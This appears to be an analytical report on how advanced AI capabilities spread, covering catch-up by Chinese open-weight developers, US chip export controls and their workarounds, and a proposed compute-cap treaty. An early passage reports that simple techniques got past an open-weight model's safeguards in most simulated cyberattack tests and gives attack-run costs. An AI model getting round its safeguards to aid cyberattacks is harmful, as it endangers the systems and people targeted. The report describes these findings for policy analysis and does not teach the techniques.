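An example of the critical period began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI also had strong cyberattack abilities. Simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of the paper's simulated tests.

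The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but Barry's estimate of six to seven months for the same model broadly supports their findings. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users.

Keeping Mythos Preview private gave defenders a head start but did not stop its hacking ability from spreading. It is hard to tell how much the restriction slowed Zhipu, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which also showed a large jump in hacking ability that April, was more widely available.

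### Can followers make up for having less compute?

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Zhipu and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, combined. By the formula above, a tenfold gap takes about ten months to close at Ho's best-guess rate and six months at the 60× rate. Most of the measured lags are shorter than ten months, which fits the faster estimates better. The comparison is loose, though, because a company's total budget is a poor guide to the size of any one training run.

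Some individual models have caught up faster. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, though it labels that figure speculative. DeepSeek-V3.2, released less than five months later, scored almost the same on Epoch AI's index with 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about 120 times less. Even at the 60× rate, closing that gap should have taken about a year. Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, so the gap probably reflects waste in Grok 4's training as well as DeepSeek's better methods.

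A follower can save compute by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or distilling their models. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Ho doubts that invention favours followers. Scarce compute pushes followers to be efficient, but testing new ideas takes a lot of compute, and the leaders can pay more for talent. Reasoning models, for example, came from OpenAI, one of the leaders.

Smaller developers can copy a leader's methods quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Even a follower that understands a new method immediately still has to train a model with it, which may take three months. Leaders can also copy from others, especially from open models.

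Distillation helps followers more than leaders because it requires a stronger model to learn from. Ho roughly estimates that it can make training several times more efficient across a broad range of abilities, and far more efficient on a narrow one. It also needs little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But small models learn less from distillation. On a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8 percent, a distilled version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent.

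Ho concluded in April 2026 that followers probably can't make up for the whole tenfold gap, but said the evidence was limited. Open models released since then have stayed close without taking the overall lead, which fits that view. The gap could also widen as American companies build larger data centres and use their best models to speed up their own research.

### Why second place is good enough for many users

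Developers can win customers without catching up with the leaders. On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that American businesses were already widely using Chinese open-weight models because of their low cost, easy customisation and near-frontier performance. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (Smalley, 2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor, which used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

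For work like this, a model only has to be good enough, so the leaders' extra ability may not be worth its price. Cheaper training only partly explains the low prices, though. The committees say that Chinese developers are sustaining heavy losses with state support, and that major ones used fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models.

The committees' chairmen also write that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. This is best read as doubt that a six-month lag is safe, since Barry still measured a lag of six to seven months in October. Six months is a short time for hospitals, banks and small firms to repair their systems.

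### What can break the pattern

The leaders' advantage shrinks when extra ability stops being useful. Pilz and colleagues point to programs that read handwritten digits, which passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, leaving little room to improve. Once the leaders reach such a performance ceiling, falling costs let everyone else catch up. If some kinds of attack have a ceiling too, a defender's better model will eventually offer little protection, although a rich defender can still run more copies of it. In biology, defence may be harder even without a ceiling, because a very capable model may not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one helped design.

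Specialised models such as ESM3 may be an exception to the rule that the biggest spenders reach dangerous abilities first. An early version of AlphaFold took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth or less of what GPT-3 needed. A small laboratory could train a model with that much compute before any large company had warned governments about such models.

Other factors slow followers down. Some methods save much more compute at large scale, so a group with a tiny budget may take far longer to catch up than the table suggests. Leading companies have also become more secretive. OpenAI published the design and training methods of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable for GPT-4 in 2023. Some leaders also design their own chips, which lowers only their own costs. These factors slow a well-funded Chinese company less than they slow a criminal group or an individual.

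But a criminal group doesn't have to train a model if it can steal one or download one that someone else has published. Once a capable developer releases a model's weights, people with no training budget can use its abilities, and nobody can recall the copies. For harms that depend on an absolute level of ability, the critical period therefore ends with the first careless release or theft, which may come long before small groups could afford the training.

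People who download a model still need chips to run it, but running it often costs little. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far as the other two, but at that price an attacker could afford to try many times.

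## Which parts of AI chip export controls weaken as chips improve?

Limits on the speed of a single chip weaken fastest, because designers build chips that fall just under them. Limits on total computing power, advanced memory and chipmaking equipment should last longer. The United States has rewritten its chip rules several times since October 2022, usually to cover something the previous version didn't.

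### How the rules define a controlled chip

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × M × bit length

*M* is the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform per second, in trillions, and the 2 is there because each step is two operations. Manufacturers' published speeds usually include both operations already, so TPP is the published speed multiplied by the bit length. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. It handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast, so the result for those is also 4,992. A chip needs a licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, which the A100 slightly exceeds.

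The other measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only the parts made with advanced transistors. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres and a density of about 6.0.

The first rule, in October 2022, required a licence only for chips that scored at least 4,800 on an earlier version of TPP and could also exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips. The data-rate condition made sense because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another.

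### Chips built to fit under the line

Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its connections slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, a similar version of the newer H100, kept its full speed at AI arithmetic but had less than half its connection speed. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s and wrote software that hid much of the delay from the slower connections.

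A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) acknowledged that chips outside the first rule could train AI models nearly as well as those it covered. The bureau dropped the connection test and required a licence for any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The bureau added the density test to prevent "the workaround of simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips". A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of about 3,960, which is below 4,800, but its density would be about 19, the same as the whole chip's.

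The bureau also created a lower tier for chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, so it falls just short of both definitions.

The H20 has only 15 percent of the H100's TPP, but it reads data from memory faster, at about 4,000 gigabytes per second compared with 3,350. A language model must read its parameters from memory repeatedly as it writes, so memory speed often limits how fast it can answer. The 2023 measures were aimed at training and did not cover memory speed, shortly before reasoning models made long answers more important.

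The government required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, then agreed that summer to grant licences in return for 15 percent of Nvidia's revenue from the sales. In December President Trump announced that China could also buy the H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and faster memory. The H200's TPP is almost seven times the H20's.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put that decision into effect in January. Exporters still need a licence, but officials now review applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. To qualify for this review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule names AMD's MI325X as another chip that qualifies. The MI325X's published speeds give it a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory speed of 6,000 gigabytes per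 second. Officials therefore drew the line just above a product already on sale, as they had often done with supercomputers.

### Limits on quantity

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to limit the total number of chips exported. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the Diffusion Rule) extended chip controls worldwide and added a control on the parameters of some closed models. Close allies could buy freely, while most other countries were each allowed 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, with exceptions for small orders and approved data centres. Even under the small-order exception, a shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s, required advance notice, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

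Counting total TPP closes the gap that Nvidia exploited with the A800 and H20. Each slower chip uses less of the allowance, but a buyer can't get more total computing power by choosing slower chips.

The January 2026 rule on the H200 also limits quantity, but the limit is relative. Shipments of a product to China can't exceed half the number shipped to American customers. The limit therefore adjusts to the size of the market without new legislation. However, it applies to each product separately, so it doesn't cap the total number of chips China can receive. It also depends on how many of an older chip Americans bought.

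### The November 2026 rule, counted in chips

All these rules applied to chips that crossed a border or changed hands, so a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in someone else's data centre. The bureau had decided in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In its October 2023 rule, the bureau noted that Chinese companies were using data centres abroad and asked cloud providers how to regulate this, but it took three more years to act.

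The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to give "a significant volume of computing power" to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China. If the data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs the licence. Data centres that already had such customers must get one within 90 days. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

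"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The number of chips this allows is

N = 12,000,000 / TPP per chip

The table uses Nvidia's published or announced speeds, without the doubled figures it advertises for calculations that can skip zeros.

| Chip | Year | Speed (trillion operations per second) | Bit length | TPP | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 |
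|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 16 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 | 2022 | 989.5 | 16 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 16 | 36,000 | 333 |
| B300 | 2025 | 15,000 | 4 | 60,000 | 200 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 35,000 | 4 | 140,000 | 86 |

From the H100 to Rubin, the number of chips needed to reach the threshold fell by a factor of 8.8 in four years, or about 1.7× a year. Nvidia sells Rubin in racks of 72, so one rack stays under the threshold and two exceed it. At the same pace, about 30 of the best chips would reach it in 2028 and about 10 in 2030. A rule written for large data centres would then apply to a few machines, and officials would have to process many more licences or raise the threshold.

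The threshold still allows the same total computing power, whichever chips supply it, but a developer can do more with that power over time. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. A developer with 758 H800s could repeat the training in about 153 days without crossing the threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability falls 10× a year, which is Ho's best guess, then a year later the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 15 days.

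The threshold is much more effective against frontier training. With 8-bit arithmetic and chips running at 40 percent of their rated speed, chips totaling 12,000,000 TPP would take about 53 years to perform 10^27 FLOP, roughly the size of the leading training runs. A Chinese company that stays within the threshold therefore can't keep up with the leaders, though it can reproduce older abilities at a falling cost.

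Companies may be able to avoid the rule by splitting work across unconnected data centres. Morrison Foerster explains that the count covers "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share work and data as a unified whole. A company that trains one model across several sites would probably have to count them together. A company that rents a few hundred chips in each of ten unconnected data centres, to run finished models or small experiments, might not.

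The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it treats as high-risk for diversion. American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The licence requirement doesn't depend on a numerical limit that becomes less effective as chips improve, since it applies to any chip advanced enough to be controlled.

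### What weakens and what lasts

Blocking sales of a particular chip generation becomes less useful as newer generations replace it. Rubin has nearly nine times the TPP of an H100, so a company limited to H100s needs about nine times as many chips for the same arithmetic, plus more electricity and networking. If better training methods reduce the compute needed for a fixed level of ability by 10× a year, they could make up for that disadvantage in a little under a year. At 3× a year, it would take two years. Chips also keep working for years, so a buyer who obtains some in every generation builds up a stock.

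A fixed threshold also becomes awkward when consumer chips cross it. The bureau's 2023 rule exempted chips that manufacturers don't design or market for data centres, to keep the controls from covering more and more ordinary products, but only below a TPP of 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, already had a TPP of about 5,300, and its successor reached about 6,700. The bureau let exporters ship such cards to China after giving notice, if officials raised no objection within 25 days. As gaming cards improve, officials will have to choose between regulating ordinary products and raising the threshold, as they did with desktop computers.

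Controls on chipmaking equipment, by contrast, get stronger as chips improve, because each new generation of chips needs more precise machines and a country without them falls further behind. The Dutch government has blocked ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China since 2019. Chinese factories have used older machines to make fairly advanced chips, but this takes more steps and produces more defective chips. The controls work best if they take effect before buyers can stockpile equipment. The US Bureau of Industry and Security refused to delay the October 2022 rule by six months because Chinese companies would have used the time to buy key equipment.

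The same reasoning applies to high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor so that it can read data quickly. Three companies, two South Korean and one American, make almost all of the advanced kind. Chinese chip designers need it even if their own processors improve. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) restricted it in December 2024, along with more chipmaking equipment. But finished AI chips come with their memory attached, so every H200 sold to China includes 141 gigabytes of the memory that Chinese manufacturers find hardest to replace.

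Even a lasting limit on chip quantity would only hold down China's share of the world's AI computing power. Total capacity has grown about 3.3× a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, and China's would grow just as fast if its share stayed constant. With methods improving 10× a year, its effective compute would grow 33× a year, so no particular AI ability would stay out of its reach for long.

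### How much computing power does China have?

The best available figures suggest that China has much less AI computing power than the United States. The United States has acquired 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022, and its share rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report on Epoch AI research. China has about 18 percent of the chips but only about 10 percent of the computing power. Its average chip is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere, as one would expect from export controls that restrict the fastest chips.

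Those estimates rely mainly on customs records from Taiwan, where companies package nearly all advanced AI chips. These records can show where a chip goes first but not where a smuggler takes it next. Chinese officials and engineers use broader measures that make the gap look smaller. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering put China's share of global computing capacity at 21 percent and the American share at 46 percent (Li, 2026, *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*). His figures cover computing capacity in general, so they don't contradict the lower figure for AI.

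China's own chips have not closed the gap so far. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Some industry analysts expected several times as many, partly because Huawei had stockpiled parts made in Taiwan. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

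Export controls explain only part of this difference, because American companies also spend far more. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the shortage at Chinese laboratories to limited capital as well as the controls. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in a single year. Without the controls, China would probably have a larger share of AI computing power than it has now, but still less than the United States.

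### Smuggling and rented chips

Smuggling makes up some of the shortfall. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it, because two countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as when the importer records where goods were made and the exporter records where it sent them first.

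If the whole difference were eight-chip H100-class servers at about $300,000 per server, it would be roughly 85,000 chips. That is about 40 times the cluster DeepSeek used for V3, so it would matter a great deal to any one laboratory but much less to the national balance. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports figures that imply a world total equal to about 44 million H100s in mid-2026, a tenth of which is 4.4 million. But Malaysia is only one route, so total smuggling could be considerably larger.

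Renting is easier than smuggling and, until November 2026, was usually legal. Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, rents Nvidia computing power to Chinese customers. *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI* (Croucher, 2026) reports that investigators have examined whether Megaspeed's chips ended up in China, which the company denies. Officials find it hard to tell renting from smuggling because the shipping records look the same at first, whether a foreign data centre with Chinese customers is an ordinary business or a place to hold chips on their way to China.

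The new rule on remote access applies based on where the customer is located, whatever model it runs. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services also give Chinese models a way to spread. A Brazilian company that downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs them on rented Nvidia chips is not based in an embargoed country, so the rule doesn't cover it. Chip controls can limit how many models a Chinese developer trains, but once the developer publishes a model, anyone with access to enough chips can run it.

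### What efficient Chinese models show

Many people took DeepSeek's success as proof that chip controls had failed. Stanford's 2026 report on AI, quoted by Futurism, found that on a public ranking of models' scores, DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, and the American lead was 2.7 percent in March 2026. The private tests described earlier show larger gaps.

DeepSeek trained V3, the model on which it built R1, on H800 chips, which Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 rule. Its success is therefore good evidence that the connection test was a mistake. It is much weaker evidence about the later rules, which covered the H800, because DeepSeek already owned its chips when those rules took effect.

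Efficient models show that a chip shortage can't keep a capable team from matching what earlier models could do. The shortage may still hurt that team, which also needs chips to run experiments and serve customers.

It is also unclear whether the controls caused Chinese developers' efficiency. Chip scarcity gave them a strong reason to save compute, but so did having less money, and developers everywhere have been cutting the compute they need. The effect of the controls depends on how much further DeepSeek would have got with as many chips as it wanted. Its chief executive complained that chip bans were the company's main problem, which suggests that it would have got further without them.

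### The lesson of CoCom

The longest test of technology controls against a rival ran from 1949 to 1994, when the United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). By the end, CoCom had 17 members, including Japan and most of NATO. Members agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and dual-use goods, and any member could veto another's request for an exception.

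Critics of CoCom point to its growing scope and to the controlled goods that got through anyway. In 1987, a panel of the US National Academies concluded that the lists had become too long and that governments should control fewer items more strictly. It also found that the Soviet effort to acquire Western technology was massive and often successful. In the best-known case, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling equipment in the early 1980s, which helped the Soviets make quieter submarine propellers. The sales became public only in 1987.

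Others judge that CoCom worked, since the Soviet Union stayed years behind in computers and microelectronics until it collapsed. In the late 1960s, Soviet planners chose to copy IBM's computers, and the copies arrived long after the originals. Stealing a machine did not enable Soviet factories to make its successor. The Toshiba case also fits this view, since the Soviet Union had to buy the equipment illegally because it couldn't build anything as good.

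CoCom was not the only cause of the Soviet lag. Central planning gave factories little reason to innovate, and the Soviet economy would probably have struggled with computers even with free access to Western ones. China has large private technology companies, a huge domestic market and an electronics industry that already supplies the world, so it is much better placed than the Soviet Union was to replace what it can't buy. But advanced chipmaking depends on fewer suppliers than most of the technologies on CoCom's lists did. The CoCom record therefore supports controls on a few hard-to-copy machines more than controls on long lists of finished products.

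### Do the controls create their own competitors?

The main long-term objection to export controls is that they speed up the development of foreign substitutes. Without Nvidia's best chips, Chinese companies have to buy from Huawei and other domestic firms, which gives those firms revenue, experience and software written for their products. If China eventually makes competitive chips, the United States will lose both sales and control over China's access to chips. Lewis, the former Commerce official, bases this argument on the history of satellites and drones.

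Supporters reply that China was trying to replace foreign chips well before 2022. It set up a national investment fund for the industry in 2014, and in 2025 its officials discouraged companies from buying even the H20 after Washington had allowed its sale. Selling more chips would therefore not end the effort, and it would give Chinese developers more computing power in the meantime. This is a good reply to the claim that looser rules would keep China dependent, but the controls may still have sped up China's progress, since a domestic chipmaker with guaranteed customers can raise money and improve faster than one competing with Nvidia.

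How soon China can make substitutes for the restricted chips depends largely on its access to chipmaking equipment. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype of the kind of machine that ASML can't sell to China, but that the prototype had not yet produced working chips. A prototype is still a long way from reliable factory production. If the equipment controls hold, demand for Huawei's chips will exceed what Chinese factories can make. Controlling finished chips but not equipment would come closest to the outcome that critics fear, because it would create demand for Chinese chips and leave China free to get the equipment to meet it.

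The disagreement is also about timing. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories and would benefit from the policy it recommends, argues that democracies already have the advantage and mainly need to avoid making it easier for China to catch up. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) compares a looser, transactional policy with strict enforcement, and considers a middle path more likely than either. It treats recursive self-improvement, the possibility that AI systems will rapidly develop better ones, as central to the debate. If that happens within a few years, a temporary lead in computing power could have lasting effects, and controls would have served their purpose even if they stopped working after ten years. If progress is slower, the strength of the Chinese chip industry in the 2030s matters more, and so does the harm from having encouraged its growth.

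## Could a legal ceiling on training compute hold for long?

A worldwide ceiling on training compute could probably hold for a few years. It could hold for decades only if governments also stopped most research into more efficient training. A ceiling is harder to make work than chip export rules, because it fails if anyone trains even one model of the forbidden kind with a permitted amount of compute.

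The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers fear that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, would cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty, to be led by the United States and China, that might have to last for decades. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a similar moratorium.

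### What the treaty would forbid

The treaty bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold and about a third of what DeepSeek used for V3. Further training of an existing model may use at most 10^23 FLOP. Runs of up to 10^22 FLOP need no permission. Larger ones need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who check that the code uses only methods on an approved list.

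Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared facility open to inspection. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and register their location, type and number, with serial numbers where available. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

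The 16-chip limit follows from the ceiling. Under realistic but favourable conditions, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24, so the owner of an unregistered cluster could break the ban only very slowly. By comparison, the American rule of November 2026 on rented computing power starts at the equivalent of 758 H100s.

If a country suspected a hidden site in another country, it could request an inspection, and inspectors would have to be let in within 24 hours. But the treaty's council must approve each inspection by consensus, and the United States and China both sit on it, so under the draft either could block an inspection of its own sites.

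### How far the ceiling would have to fall

In a 1974 arms treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. An explosion of that size is as powerful now as it was then, but a training run of 10^24 FLOP produces a better model every year. To keep the same abilities out of reach, governments would have to divide the ceiling each year by *g*, the factor by which the compute needed for those abilities falls in a year. The table applies this to three years of progress. Its last column shows the largest unregistered cluster that would still need two years to reach the ceiling.

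| Yearly fall (g) | Ceiling after three years | Time for 16 H100s to reach it | Largest unregistered cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× (the rate the treaty's authors use) | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 27 days | 0.6 of an H100 |
| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 10^21 FLOP | 18 hours | 0.016 of an H100 |

At the slower rate, two RTX 4090 gaming cards from 2022 would together exceed the cluster limit. At the faster rate, a single card would reach about twenty times the limit. Scher and colleagues accept that ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous if progress continued. They doubt that governments could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

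Inspectors would have trouble long before that. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect that those with fewer than 100 could be quite hard to find. The treaty's starting limit of 16 chips is therefore below the size they are confident of detecting.

The ceiling would not have to fall immediately, because it starts well below the leading training runs. Nobody knows how much compute the first model the treaty must prevent would take today, but suppose it is 10^27 FLOP, about the size of those runs. That requirement would drop below the 10^24 ceiling after 6.3 years if better methods cut it by a factor of 3 each year, or after three years if they cut it by a factor of 10.

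Progress might also slow under the treaty, because the gains that depend on ever larger training runs would stop growing. Forethought estimates progress of 1.9× a year with compute held at a very small scale. At that rate, the same thousandfold fall would take almost eleven years, which is a useful delay but much shorter than the decades intended.

The treaty at least allows its limits to change quickly. The head of its technical body could lower the compute ceiling or the cluster limit immediately, but the United States and China would both have to agree to keep the change beyond 30 days. Each cut in the cluster limit would also require more people to register their chips.

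### Why the authors would also restrict research

Scher and colleagues want to limit research because better methods could undo the rest of the treaty. They worry about both the steady yearly decline in the compute needed for training and sudden drops. They cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A completely different approach to AI might need so little compute that a ceiling would be irrelevant.

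The treaty would therefore restrict work on training general-purpose models more efficiently, on spreading training across unmonitored sites, and on designing or manufacturing better AI chips. A technical body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban. Countries could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal if it did not advance general abilities.

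A compute ceiling would do little to stop algorithmic research without a separate ban. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop 36 pre-training innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible under either a cap of eight H100s or a cap on total operations equal to those used to train GPT-2. The treaty doesn't require clusters of 16 H100s to be registered, so researchers could do much of the banned work on hardware that nobody inspects.

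Barnett counted only the compute used for experiments in the papers that introduced each idea. Including failed attempts and later tests at larger scale would raise the total, although researchers short of compute would also use it more carefully. The compute used to develop innovations was growing about 2.5× a year, which suggests that a cap could slow research more in the future than it would have in the past.

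### Could anyone verify a research ban?

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 measures that might help verify such restrictions and considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most promising against secret projects. American financial regulators already reward whistleblowers with 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected, and have paid out over $2 billion since 2010. For known AI companies, Scher prefers software that reads their code and alerts a human inspector only when it finds something suspicious.

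Checking large training runs for unfamiliar methods would also help. A secret team might invent a better method on a few chips, but it could not use the method in a registered data centre without inspectors noticing. This would make secret research less valuable, though it would not stop the team from using the method in a secret data centre.

The number of people to watch is fairly small. Scher estimates that there are tens of thousands of relevant researchers, and expects a ban to cut the total effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, because most people obey the law and investors would leave. Scher calls this range speculative. Scher also says that no known method could reliably find every cluster of about eight H100s, and is undecided about how well countries could verify a ban.

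Many of the tools for verifying compliance do not exist yet. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of development, though inspectors with physical access could often do the same checks. Most of this work comes from MIRI, which wants a halt to AI development, so its doubts about verification deserve particular weight because they weaken its own case.

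### The cost to science and liberty

Scher and colleagues expect little damage outside AI. That seems optimistic for the limits on chipmaking, because some of the processes used to make AI chips are also used for smartphone chips. Within AI, the ban would cover work that lowers training costs for everyone, including universities.

Enforcement would mean monitoring people as well as machines. The treaty suggests that American and Chinese officials interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher's longer list includes monitoring software on work computers, sting operations and lie detectors, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that some measures may prove undesirable.

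American law would be a serious obstacle to classifying AI research. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that courts would treat classification as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before publication. Courts presume such bans unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. The government would struggle to show this for a paper that makes training 20 percent cheaper, even if a hundred such papers together would defeat the treaty.

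The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, which makes information about nuclear weapons design secret from the moment anyone produces it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that is constitutional, because the government dropped a 1979 case over an article about the hydrogen bomb. Daniel Bernstein's encryption case also ended without a binding answer. Mark and Scher think a limit on releasing model weights would have a better chance, because weights are instructions to a machine and people do not use them to exchange ideas.

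Scher and colleagues respond to the charge that the treaty would help authoritarian governments by arguing that the present course is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. This reply depends on superintelligence being near and controllable by its owners. Someone who doubts either will see the treaty mainly as a source of new surveillance powers.

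### When AI systems do the research

Most of these checks depend on human experts doing the research. Once AI systems can do it, a secret project needs only chips and a copy of a capable model, which, unlike a human expert, cannot be interviewed or persuaded to defect. One advantage, according to Scher, is that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people.

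Governments would then have to control running models as well as training them, and running a model takes far fewer chips. The parameters of the largest open-weight models occupy about one terabyte. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest the treaty allows without registration, has 1.28 terabytes of memory, so it could hold one of these models.

The treaty reflects a judgment that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much on their own. That judgment soon became doubtful, given the signs in 2026 that AI may already be speeding up such research.

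### Training across many small sites

A cluster limit also depends on large training runs needing large data centres. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warn in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that spreading a run across many places makes it harder to detect and shut down. Rahman (May 2026) found in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that developers could train large models across many small sites, at extra cost.

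Rahman recommends tracking chips, rewarding whistleblowers, examining financial records and limiting the memory as well as the speed of unregistered clusters. Each measure has weaknesses. Smuggled chips leave few records, and lower cluster limits mean inspecting more ordinary owners. Internet providers could look for suspicious traffic, but a skilled team might disguise it.

### Which losses could governments reverse?

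*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the option to restrain AI even if they later agreed that they should. It uses the MIRI treaty as its model and sorts fifteen developments by how easily governments could undo them.

| Barnett's judgement | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Better algorithms; new approaches to AI and greater use of inference compute; the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; the release of AI that can operate and spread on its own |
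| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; distributed training; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; a less favourable balance of power |
| Reversible | Tampering with chip monitoring; the political influence of AI companies; refusal to accept inspections; weak enforcement |

These are one researcher's judgements rather than measurements, but the pattern is plausible and fits the history of encryption. The permanent losses mostly involve knowledge or files, which people can copy. Even if a company deleted a dangerous model, it could not prove to a rival government that no copies remained. Political changes, however, can be reversed, and the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust.

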